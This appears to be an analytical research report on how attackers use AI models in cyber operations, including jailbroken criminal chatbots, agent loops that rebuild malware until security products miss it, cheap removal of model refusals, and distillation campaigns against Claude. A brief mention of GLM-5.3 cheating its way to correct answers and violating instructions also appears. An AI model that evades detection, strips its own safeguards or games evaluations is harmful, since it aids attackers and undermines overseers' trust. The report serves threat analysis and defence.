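Software that summarizes crime reports is not malicious by most definitions, and a government may regard much more intrusive monitoring as lawful policing. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson (2026) warns that AI can profile people at scale and flag them for suppression before dissent emerges. The same model could summarize reports or profile people, so judging whether its use is malicious requires knowing whom the police watch and what happens to those people.

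### Flashpoint and Trend Micro on criminal models

Criminals don't publish papers about their models, so outsiders depend on companies that watch underground markets. Two of these companies disagree. Flashpoint's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) covers January to June 2026 and reports that criminals were "systematically developing bespoke, malicious LLMs or engineering complex API bypass frameworks." It also says "cybercrime-trained" tools are widely available for criminals to run on their own computers.

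Trend Micro researchers Ciancaglini and Sancho, however, found in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that criminals still relied on jailbroken commercial models in 2025. They saw no "genuinely homegrown models running on dedicated criminal infrastructure."

Flashpoint's claim also covers API bypass frameworks, which are software for getting around the restrictions on a commercial model. This is roughly what Trend Micro says criminals use. If most of Flashpoint's cases were of this kind, the two companies would hardly disagree. But Flashpoint doesn't say how many were, and elsewhere it again groups "illicitly-trained models" with "jailbroken variants."

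Flashpoint monitors a very large collection of forums and chat channels, and its main figure is 22 million posts that discussed or advertised AI for criminal purposes. The number of posts is a poor measure of how many models exist. In the Malla study, only a tiny fraction of the listings offered language-model services. The same advertisement can also appear many times, and Flashpoint mentions heavy spamming on the channels where criminals sell these tools.

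Flashpoint doesn't name any custom model or publish weights, training data or test results. Its account of where the activity takes place is also hard to check. It finds criminal AI offerings mainly on Telegram, followed by Reddit, GitHub and Pastebin, but says most development happens in closely vetted forums and encrypted chats. Criminals may well sell publicly what they build in private, but then the products should be available to examine, and Flashpoint doesn't describe examining one.

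Ciancaglini and Sancho report that KawaiiGPT, a free program on GitHub, relies on existing models, including DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2, and that DevilGPT mostly collects other AI tools. Another operation using the WormGPT name is seeking investors for a "next-generation unconstrained LLM" and claims to have raised more than $3 million from 147 people. Trend Micro is skeptical of that figure. Even if it is accurate, it does not show that the operation can build the model.

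Trend Micro rejects the idea that criminals have built their own models. Its best evidence is its study of Xanthorox, and Google Threat Intelligence Group confirmed that Xanthorox relies on commercial models. But Ciancaglini and Sancho also call Xanthorox a "fine-tuned Gemini model" and include "targeted fine-tuning" among the methods criminals use. The only published evidence for this fine-tuning is the chatbot's own answers, so the claim is weakly supported.

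The researchers argue convincingly that building a competitive model from scratch would be too expensive for criminals, but fine-tuning an open-weight model costs far less. A study of products for sale would also be unlikely to find a fine-tuned model that a criminal kept for private use.

The companies' accounts cover different periods, so the market could have changed in early 2026. But the products that other investigators examined that year, such as the Grok-based Kriminal, show little sign of a change. Trend Micro's account better fits the published evidence on criminal chatbots sold on the open market.

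Flashpoint could strengthen its case by publishing details of a single recovered model and its training data, which nobody has done for WormGPT either.

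## Attack tools that test and revise their output without training

Investigators have much better evidence of attackers who build a testing process around a model without changing the model itself. These run-time feedback loops are the most advanced use of test results that investigators have described in real operations. Anthropic saw them in the GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 espionage cases, and Google has described related methods among groups linked to North Korea and China.

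### What remains after a loop ends

Programmers use the same method for ordinary work. Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year, and supplies a file of tests. The model's first version accepts every year divisible by four. It passes the test for 2024 but fails the one for 1900, which was not a leap year. The agent sends this result back to the model, which rewrites the function to reject all years ending in 00. The test for 1900 now passes, but the one for 2000, which was a leap year, fails. On the third try, the model rejects years ending in 00 unless they are divisible by 400, and every test passes.

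The programmer now has a corrected function and a set of tests that will catch the same mistake if it comes back. The agent may also have saved a note about century years, or added a line to its standing instructions telling it to check them. All of this is text in files, so if the programmer deletes the files and asks again tomorrow, the model is as likely to get 1900 wrong as it was today. Reinforcement learning with the same tests would have changed the model's parameters, so the improvement would survive the deletion.

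One advantage of notes over trained weights is that they are easy to move between models. The programmer can give the note about century years to any other model that reads English, but can't simply copy a change in one model's weights into a different model. An attacker who loses an account or switches to a newer model can therefore keep most of what earlier runs produced.

### GTG-20006

Espionage groups have traditionally used a hacking tool until security companies learned to recognize it, then spent time and money building another. GTG-20006 handed much of that work to AI agents. According to Anthropic, the agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When a product did, the agents modified, rebuilt and retested the program until it was no longer detected and the new version was ready for live operations.

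This job suits a loop because the test gives a clear result that software can read without a person. The rebuilt malware persisted, as did a set of "skills," saved instructions for how Claude Code should carry out a task. In the group's phishing work, a person stepped in mainly to refine those skills. People also made each decision about whom to target.

Anthropic could see the group's use of Claude, so its account is good evidence that the loop existed. It is weaker evidence of how well the loop worked, because Anthropic doesn't report how many times the agents rebuilt a tool, how long a rebuild took or how long the new versions escaped notice. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted the burden of this contest back onto defenders, but it qualifies its claim that attackers can now outpace them with "at least in theory".

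The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. It also used phishing and stolen passwords, so the thefts can't be attributed to the rebuilding loop alone.

The group also did not break into all of the more than 20 organizations that Anthropic counted as targets. The count includes some that only appeared in the group's plans or that it only scouted. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* overstates Anthropic's findings by saying the campaign "hit" more than 20 organizations.

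Several kinds of evidence link the group to the Russian government. One operator, who used the name "JackPoterz," spoke Russian, and Anthropic judged the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The group had also tampered with hotel Wi-Fi networks to reach guests' devices, in a campaign that Microsoft (2026) had described in July. Microsoft attributes that campaign to a branch of Midnight Blizzard because its techniques and victims resembled those of another branch. The American and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

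Two governments therefore support the last step, while the earlier steps are companies' judgments based on resemblance. The companies' findings are also not fully independent, since Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with its investigation. Resemblance can also mislead, and Microsoft noticed some similarities to an operation by Forest Blizzard, its name for APT28, the group that Ukrainian investigators linked to LameHug. The case for Russian espionage is strong, though somewhat weaker for the SVR in particular.

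### GTG-10007

The Chinese-speaking operators of GTG-10007 ran an agent in a loop to look for unknown flaws in other companies' products. The agent examined a product's software, suggested where a flaw might be, and wrote code to test the idea. It then ran the code against a copy of the product in the group's own lab. If the code failed, the agent revised it and tried again. Code that worked went into a private collection. The research continued while the operators were away.

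One of these workflows, aimed at network equipment, found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. Anthropic doesn't say how many turned out to be real. The group also studied a major security product and, in its own lab, confirmed several previously unknown flaws in it.

Besides working code, GTG-10007 saved target lists, stolen passwords, a record of its progress and standing instructions, so that each session could start where the previous one had stopped. Its agents also consulted a knowledge base that the group built up over time. An operation like this can improve from month to month through what it saves in its files, though from the outside it may look as if someone is training the model.

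In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese group that had also given its AI agents a memory. The group used the agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The memory system kept track of what the agents had found out about the targets, which helped them choose the next tool.

The evidence about who ran GTG-10007 is detailed, but most of it concerns individuals and none of it identifies a sponsor. For example, Anthropic found that the student who was interviewing for a job in offensive security had earlier interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company.

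The group's possible link to a government is inferred from what it collected, which matches state intelligence priorities. Thirteen agents gathered this material on a schedule from public sources such as American military publications and contract notices. A contractor hoping to win government business might collect the same things. The group also scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, but its hands-on break-ins were all against victims in China, an odd choice for a foreign intelligence service. The published evidence supports only the description "Chinese-speaking operators."

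Two investigations by the security company Hunt.io show why an attacker's language and malware are poor evidence of who sponsors the attack. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* describes SecFlow, a system that divided its work among Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek. Its most extensive break-in was at the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing. In *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), investigators followed servers used by a malware program and found attack scripts and logs in an open directory. Another company had earlier called that program only "suspected China-linked."

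Anthropic argues that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because criminals and lone hacktivists ran similar systems in the same months. Some of them used attack software that anyone can download.

### APT45 and practice targets

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the North Korea-linked group APT45 used thousands of prompts about known vulnerabilities and attack code to build a larger and more reliable collection of attacks than it could practically have managed without AI.

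A feedback loop uses the result of one attempt to shape the next, so a program that only repeats the same question for a thousand vulnerabilities doesn't have one. Google describes APT45's prompts as recursive and mentions checking, which suggests that the group used at least some feedback. But Google doesn't describe what happened after a failed check, so it is unclear how much the model revised its output.

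Google also saw attackers try out AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable systems. It reasonably took this as a sign that they were interested in making AI-written attack code more reliable before using it. Such practice systems are common in security work, and Lin and colleagues used one to test the criminal chatbots in the Malla study.

If APT45 saved every attempt with its result, those records could help train another model. Google does not report that APT45 kept such records or trained a model on them.

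### The WooYun library

The Claude add-on that attackers tried out draws on 85,000 past vulnerability cases from WooYun, a Chinese platform where researchers reported flaws they had found in companies' systems. The add-on is a public project that condenses these cases into reference material for Claude Code. Google describes the mechanism as in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from material in its input. Descriptions of past flaws make the model more likely to look for similar ones in the code it is examining.

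Google describes attackers using the knowledge base only to prime AI models, though someone could also fine-tune an open-weight model on the same cases. Google calls the knowledge base "distilled," which here means condensed, not that one model was trained on another's outputs. Verdict, a business news site, wrote that attackers use it "to train or prime" AI models, which confuses two different processes.

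Google thinks the library could help a model find errors in a program's logic that it would otherwise miss. That is plausible, but the newest cases date from 2016, and a leading model's training data probably already includes many descriptions of similar flaws.

### Less human involvement

During 2026, attackers came to rely less on people to keep these systems running. CyberInsider, summarizing Google's September findings, describes a criminal who built and launched a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. Written instruction files guided the agents, which fixed errors as they worked. On another attacker's exposed server, Google found a scouting system with separate files for instructions, knowledge and memory.

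State-linked groups were not always ahead. One China-linked espionage group tried to build an agent that would observe a target and decide what to do next, but did not complete it. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a different China-linked group that was asking several models to help debug an automated attack system. At that point, Google had not seen anyone use a fully automated system to find and exploit unknown flaws in real targets.

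Two months later, Google reported an attack that it believes was the first to run from start to finish without a person. The attackers' system, which Google named exploit_agent, watched for security updates to popular web software, worked out what each update had fixed, then used that information to write and launch attacks. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system combined leading commercial models with models the attackers could host themselves. Data on the server suggested that the victims were mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education.

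Google did not name a group or government. It described the attackers as Russian-speaking because of comments in the code, including one with instructions on where to enter API keys. Such comments are reasonable evidence of the language a developer works in, but they don't indicate a sponsor.

A system can run without people and still make little use of feedback. Otto and Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, both report that exploit_agent launched its attacks automatically, but neither describes it revising an attack that failed. Automation without good testing can produce many useless programs. After developers fixed two flaws in the web programming language PHP on October 21, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

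### How far loops can replace training

For a particular job with a clear test, a loop that checks a model's output and retries after failures can do much of what an attacker might otherwise want from training. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete all ten without a mistake only 11% of the time. If a test catches every mistake and the same model gets up to three tries at each step, each step succeeds 99.2% of the time and the whole task succeeds 92% of the time.

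The calculation assumes that the tries are independent. In practice, an error message may help the model do better on the next try, or the model may keep making the same mistake.

Retrying helps much less when the model rarely succeeds at an essential step. If it succeeds once in a thousand tries, three tries give it a 0.3% chance and fifty tries about 5%. A saved note can supply a missing fact, such as the rule about century years, but it is much less useful to a model that can't follow the reasoning the task requires.

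Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, suggest that the length of attack an AI can complete depends on both the model and how much output it is allowed to produce. According to *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reliably carry out attacks that would take a person three hours. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had managed 30-minute attacks when it came out. The institute had limited the models to 2.5 million tokens of output, and when it raised the limit, they completed longer attacks.

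An attacker who rents commercial models can switch to a stronger one when it is released and keep using the notes and tests from the old one. Someone who runs a small model at home can build the same test-and-revise loop but is limited by that model's abilities. The loop also doesn't make a model stronger in general. Notes on flaws in network equipment may help with similar equipment, but they won't improve the model's phishing emails or its grasp of an unfamiliar programming language.

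Loops also depend on a good test. GTG-10007 could try code on a copy of a product as often as it liked, but a copy may differ from the system a victim actually runs. In a live network, failed attempts can alert the defenders, and Riley notes that unrestricted automated attacks are easier to detect for now because they leave a noisy trail. Phishing emails are even harder to test because the recipient may take days to respond or never open them.

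Each retry also uses computing time, and the model is unchanged when the next task starts, so the attacker keeps running retries that a better-trained model might not need. Attackers who use stolen API keys make someone else pay for them. But a loop built on Claude also sends its prompts to Anthropic, which is how the company saw what GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 were doing. Banning an account doesn't delete the files on an attacker's own computer, so either group could resume with another model, though its results would depend on that model's capabilities.

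## Reinforcement learning on outcomes: what is on the public record

GTG-20006 and GTG-10007 used test results to improve their tools, but the model they relied on stayed the same. Outcome-based reinforcement learning would have used those results to change the model itself. As of December 2026, investigators had not reported such training in any of the criminal or state-linked operations covered here. The best public evidence of what this training could do for an attacker comes from OpenAI, which tried it on its own open-weight model.

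### The search for a real case

Several striking recent attacks used existing models. PromptSpy, a malicious Android program, sends a description of the victim's screen to Google's Gemini and receives instructions on where to tap and swipe. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the requests went to a small commercial version of Gemini, so the attackers had no weights to train.

The same Google report describes a less certain case, in which criminals planning a mass attack had a program that exploited a previously unknown flaw in a popular web administration tool. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped them find the flaw and write the program, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not believe the model was Gemini and did not name another. The code's style can show that a model wrote it, but not whether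 someone had trained that model for the job. The case can be explained without special training, since Google notes that leading models are already good at spotting this kind of logic error.

TrendAI's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026) reports that China-aligned groups also used AI to improve their attack code in the first half of 2026. They built malware through repeated "vibe coding," or describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it. In one case, an AI agent scouted a network and spread through it on its own.

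Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) compares the effect of AI with that of Tycoon2FA, a subscription service for identity theft. Microsoft argues that both let ordinary criminals do things that used to require expertise, without training anything.

Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) comes closest to reporting a case of reinforcement learning when it mentions "illicitly-trained" models. The phrase could easily refer to supervised fine-tuning on stolen data or to a hobbyist's uncensored model, so it is not evidence of reinforcement learning.

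The table lists the main sources behind the negative finding. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) is the Cisco Talos analysis of prompt logs from attackers' machines.

| Source | Period or date | Closest thing to training in the attacks described |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misuse report | December 2025 to August 2026 | Loops that tested and revised malware and attack code |
| Anthropic, banned accounts | March 2025 to March 2026 | Software around Claude that linked attack techniques together |
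| Google Threat Intelligence Group | May 2026 | A library of past vulnerabilities added to a model's context |
| Biasini | August 2026 | Repeated requests to commercial coding tools |
| TrendAI | January to June 2026 | Malware written through repeated prompting |
| Flashpoint | January to June 2026 | "Illicitly-trained" models, with no method given |

The finding also covers CopyCop, LameHug, CLOSEDQUORUM and the criminal chatbots. It covers only the Chinese influence operation already described from OpenAI's regular threat reports, and only CERT-UA's account of LameHug from the reports of national cyber agencies. It covers only part of the long reports that Google published on September 8 and November 16, 2026. One well-documented case in the material not covered would overturn the finding.

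### OpenAI's worst-case test

Attackers can train away an open-weight model's refusals, so developers' frequent tests of how reliably a new model refuses harmful requests reveal little about what an attacker could do with the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as they thought a capable attacker might. They used reinforcement learning to make one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. OpenAI kept both versions private and released the ordinary model in August 2025.

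Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with expert staff, good equipment for reinforcement learning and at least $1 million to spend on computing. That is at least 50 times the top of the $10,000 to $20,000 range that Tencent's researchers gave for published training runs on smaller models. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train a finished one much further. The study also used OpenAI's own training software, which outsiders don't have. It therefore estimates what something like a government or a large company could do, and is a poor guide to what a seller like Rafael Morais could have done.

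*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers often leave such assumptions vague, which makes their tests hard to interpret. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes, including technical skill, money and time. By that standard, OpenAI's description covers skill and money fairly well but doesn't specify how much time the attacker would have.

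The study compared the trained versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High," the company's label for a model that could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

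Training clearly improved the biology scores, though some of the improvement came simply from answering the questions, since the ordinary gpt-oss had scored zero on one test because it refused to answer. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main tests and lower on the other three. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it was about level with o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model with web access. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

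The cybersecurity results were much weaker. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the trained model did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher than both. Without hints, no model got through any of the five simulated computer networks it was tested on (four easy, one of medium difficulty).

The gain was probably small for two reasons. First, the original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Second, most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early, which had little to do with hacking. OpenAI had already put the model through extensive reinforcement learning for general work of this kind, and more training in one specialty did not fix these problems.

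Wallace and colleagues also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone could make that many attempts while searching for flaws in a copy of a program at home, but would probably attract attention doing so on a live network.

OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer because the study contributed to its decision to release the model. Its own Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Still, OpenAI's training software should have improved the model more than most attackers could. However, the researchers acknowledge that they had limited training material and gave the model fairly simple tools, so a patient attacker might get further.

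The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness. The researchers trained gpt-oss further for the tests but left DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 unchanged, although a real attacker could have trained any of the four. The results therefore probably exaggerate how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already get, and understate what they could do with the other three.

### Stronger models since the OpenAI study

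The models in OpenAI's test are now well behind the best open-weight ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives preliminary results from a small set of tests that the British and American government institutes ran in July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of writing attack code for 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cybersecurity a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not manage to run code of its choice through any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so for 20 on average.

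Kimi K3 also completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models managed six and seven out of ten. A human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. The network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, so these results do not show how often the models would succeed against a well-run company.

The institutes tested the model as Moonshot provided it and did not report training it further, so the results do not show what a well-funded attacker could make of it. They do suggest that one obstacle to such training has become smaller. Reinforcement learning needs some early success, and gpt-oss never got through a simulated network without hints, so training it directly on that task would probably have given it nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts would not have this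 problem on this network. But one success in ten is a very rough estimate, and each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

Removing refusals is far cheaper than adding skill. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 study of Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, in which an expert cut the model's refusals on standard tests of harmful requests from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. The OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker with at least 2,000 times as much money and found little improvement in hacking ability. The Kimi result concerns what a model will agree to do and is not evidence about outcome-based training.

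The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) calls for requiring tests like OpenAI's before any open-weight release. It argues that the worst someone could do with a model may be worse than ordinary tests of its answers show. Developers would also have to consider other changes to the model, such as merging it with another or editing its weights directly. Current safeguards usually fail against the full range of such changes.

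Security researchers have publicly demonstrated reinforcement learning on an offensive task, according to Thinkst's *Training Specialist Models* (2025), a summary of a conference talk. Companies are also building specialized models for defenders. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* presents the company's first cybersecurity model and calls the field "a live reinforcement learning loop." That phrase describes how defenders' daily work produces results to learn from, so on its own it would be weak evidence of how Microsoft trained the model.

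### Military research and simulated combat

Chinese military research includes examples of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but none of an attack that used a language model trained on outcomes. ChatBIT's developers used supervised fine-tuning. In the radar-jamming study from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, the agents trained with reinforcement learning were separate from Llama.

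That study also took place entirely in simulated air combat. A simulator can score an attempt at once, and a failed attempt uses up only computing time. A real opponent may use equipment that the simulator leaves out, or change tactics after the first attempt. A rising score in the simulator is therefore evidence that the agents learned the simulator's version of the problem, not that anyone has installed them on an aircraft or that they would work there.

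Two projects are a small sample of what military universities and institutes may have tried, so the negative finding is weaker for them than for criminal chatbots.

Some direct evidence shows people with apparent military links using models through ordinary commercial services. Anthropic describes a person, probably affiliated with China's military, who tried to use Moonshot's Kimi to analyze surveillance footage of one individual. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities. Moonshot had secretly forwarded the request to Claude, so the user was unknowingly relying on an American model. DeepSeek similarly forwarded requests from a technician working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defense ministry. Neither user needed to train a model or could be sure which model was answering.

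### The dispute over Zhipu, Xiaomi and distillation

The closest disputed case involves commercial AI developers in China. Anthropic accuses them of secretly using Claude to train their own models, including for reinforcement learning and, in one case, to improve the models' hacking skills. These companies sell or give away general-purpose models, and Anthropic has not shown that any of them used the resulting models to attack anyone.

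AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic objects to its use by competitors who hide their identity and break Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers, which Anthropic believes was for reinforcement learning. If so, Claude served as the verifier for DeepSeek's model.

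By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies. The largest campaign, Alibaba's, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the software environments in which it trains models by reinforcement learning.

The accusation against Zhipu, which operates abroad as Z.ai, is the most relevant to cybersecurity. Anthropic says that before the release of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers created hacking puzzles from public information about vulnerabilities, collected solutions from another American company's leading model, and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. It says they had first tried Anthropic's stronger Fable model but gave up because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered.

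The phone maker Xiaomi allegedly took conversations and coding sessions from users of its MiMo models and ran them through Claude. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests over 20 days in March and April 2026. It says Xiaomi wanted the material for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The sessions came from ordinary customers, many of them software developers, and Anthropic does not say they were used to train a model to carry out attacks.

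Neither account documents an attacker using outcome-based reinforcement learning. Copying another model's solutions is distillation, even when the solutions are to hacking puzzles. Anthropic does not describe what training Zhipu did with the puzzle solutions. It says separately that Zhipu had Claude judge answers, filter training data and write tasks, and likely used the results throughout its training process, which could include reinforcement learning. Xiaomi's case included reinforcement learning, but on general work. Hacking puzzles are also a normal way to train and test security professionals, and OpenAI used them to test gpt-oss.

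Anthropic can see what the companies asked Claude to do, and it attributes the campaigns to them with high confidence. It usually can't see what they did afterward on their own computers. It could see more of the training at SenseTime, another of the accused companies, which used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. For the others, Anthropic has to infer more from the requests. Its account includes no reply from Zhipu or Xiaomi. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports the export controls that limit their access to chips, so it has an interest in arguing that their progress depends on copying.

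The cases could still matter to attackers indirectly. Anthropic argues that a distilled model can gain the original model's abilities without its safeguards. In its own experiments, a model distilled from a leading one could help with dangerous biological or cybersecurity tasks even when the exchanges used to train it contained little about either subject. If a company publishes the weights of such a model, a criminal could download it and use those abilities without having to do the training.

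In outside tests, the company Irregular found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 can carry out attacks with several stages, and that it violated instructions in a separate evaluation (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The tests don't show where its hacking ability came from. Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 had already reached step 11, on average, of the simulated company attack that Kimi K3 once completed, so some of that ability probably predates the campaign Anthropic described.

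## How much the absence of reports shows

Investigators have not publicly reported an attacker who trained a language model by outcome-based reinforcement learning. Either no attacker has done it, or one has and nobody in a position to publish found out. Suppose a small group downloads an open-weight model, spends a month on its own computers training it to find flaws in a copy of a company's product, and uses one of those flaws to break into a single network. Whether anyone would learn about the training depends on who comes across the group and what they can see.

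### Where investigators look

AI companies mainly see activity on their own services. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators find suspicious activity on Claude through detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public sources. Anthropic would receive no data from a model that a group runs on its own computers.

Anthropic has still caught a few people who trained models or ran them privately, because they also used Claude for other work. A freelance team in Russia, GTG-27005, rented a machine with graphics processors and trained an image classifier on Ukrainian combat footage to sort targets into "enemy" and "friendly" for a planned swarm of attack drones. Anthropic could see this because the team wrote and tested the drones' software with Claude Code. A team training a language model on outcomes might also ask a commercial model for help with the code, though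 this classifier was not that kind of model.

A consultant in Mali used Claude to write a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The platform runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account. Anthropic linked another user to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Science, which employed some of ChatBIT's developers. That user connected a private model to software for planning attacks on air defenses, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone had customized the model.

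A more careful builder could write the code without a commercial model. Some people also hide their requests to commercial models. A platform for virologists and other life scientists used Claude through a "zero data retention" service, which keeps no copy of customers' requests.

Researchers who watch criminal forums see only what people advertise or discuss there, and the imaginary group has nothing to sell and no reason to post. Flashpoint, which claims that criminals build custom models, acknowledges that private, local models create "a major visibility gap for defenders." If Flashpoint is right, a lack of forum posts about custom models could mean that criminals have lost interest in them or that they no longer need help from other forum users.

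Security companies examine malware and victims' computers. They might recover the program that exploited the flaw and a record of what the intruder did next, but the model and its training logs would still be on the group's computers.

Police who seized the attackers' computers would have the best evidence, because they might find both the altered weights and the training records. But they would have to identify a suspect first, and by then the group might have encrypted its drives or erased a rented machine. Prosecutors can also prove a break-in without working out how the intruder made his tools. There is no published police examination of the attacker's computers for any of the attacks described so far.

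Weapons investigators have an advantage because they can examine the wreckage a missile leaves at its target. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside researchers have traditionally pieced together details of weapons programs from recovered hardware and public sources. An attacker, however, can use an AI model for months without sending any part of it to a victim.

### What a finished attack reveals

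The criminals' program that Google described in May 2026 shows how little an investigator can learn from the attack itself. SecurityWeek describes it as a Python script for getting past two-factor authentication, an extra login check. The script exploited a previously unknown flaw, and Google believed AI had helped develop it. Google said it had not identified an attacker using such an exploit before.

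The criminals could have taken a minute to delete the clues that pointed to AI, such as the detailed help text that SiliconANGLE (2026) mentions. Google might then have had much less reason to suspect AI, let alone a specially trained model.

An impressive program wouldn't show whether a group had customized a model either. A skilled person, a stronger commercial model, or an ordinary model after a thousand failed attempts in a private lab could produce exactly the same file as a model trained with reinforcement learning. Even if an attack seemed beyond every known model, a person might have done the difficult part.

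Better evidence would have to come from the attacker's side. A former member of a group could describe the work, or someone could leak internal documents, as happened at GoLaxy. An exposed server might contain the training files. The owner of a hacked server gave OALABS its logs, and Cisco Talos found others that attackers had left in the open. A company that rents out processors could show that a customer paid for a month of heavy computing, but not necessarily what the customer was training.

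Requests to a commercial model can also reveal that the sender is training another model elsewhere, as SenseTime's requests to Claude did. In its February report on DeepSeek, Anthropic said it had traced accounts to particular researchers using data attached to their requests. An investigator with similar records of an attacker's requests could identify the person doing the training and perhaps the method.

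Most of these routes depend on someone choosing to talk or making a mistake, as the hacker who gave Claude his résumé did. A disciplined team would make fewer mistakes, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless people. Similarly, Anthropic treats openly malicious requests about biology as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated.

### Requests secretly relayed to Claude

Even an attacker may be wrong about which model he used. Anthropic says that over one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if they came from Kimi. The requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

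DeepSeek was allegedly more selective, looking for text that showed a customer was using its model through a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and sending some of those customers' requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic believes these customers probably didn't know. It says it does not know whether Moonshot told its own customers.

This complicates any investigation that relies on logs from an attacker's computer. The logs might list Kimi as the model when Claude wrote the answers. The suspected Chinese operators whose files Hunt.io found used both Claude Code and DeepSeek. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek relayed their requests, but their files might not show it if it had.

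An attacker could also train a smaller model on answers from an online service labeled "Kimi" without knowing that they came from Claude. Running Kimi's downloaded weights on a private machine avoids this problem, so a weight file is much better evidence of which model was used than the name of an online service.

Anthropic's account is detailed, but outsiders can't check most of it. News reports such as Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) rightly present the relaying as an allegation. 林 points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (2026) that Anthropic is both the accuser and Claude's supplier. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry sent outside office hours. The share of either company's traffic that went to Claude is also unclear.

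China's internet regulator seems to have taken the allegation seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* cites people with knowledge of an investigation into both companies, though an investigation does not confirm that the relaying happened. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that Alibaba's larger distillation campaign is not the focus. The regulator is apparently more worried about Chinese users' data reaching an American company than about the copying of Claude.

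There is independent evidence that other services mislabel their models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the University of Waterloo, identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to leading models, and 187 academic papers that had used them. An audit of three services found signs that some connections led to a different model from the one advertised. If scientists can publish results without noticing such a switch, a criminal could easily miss one too.

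### Incentives to publish

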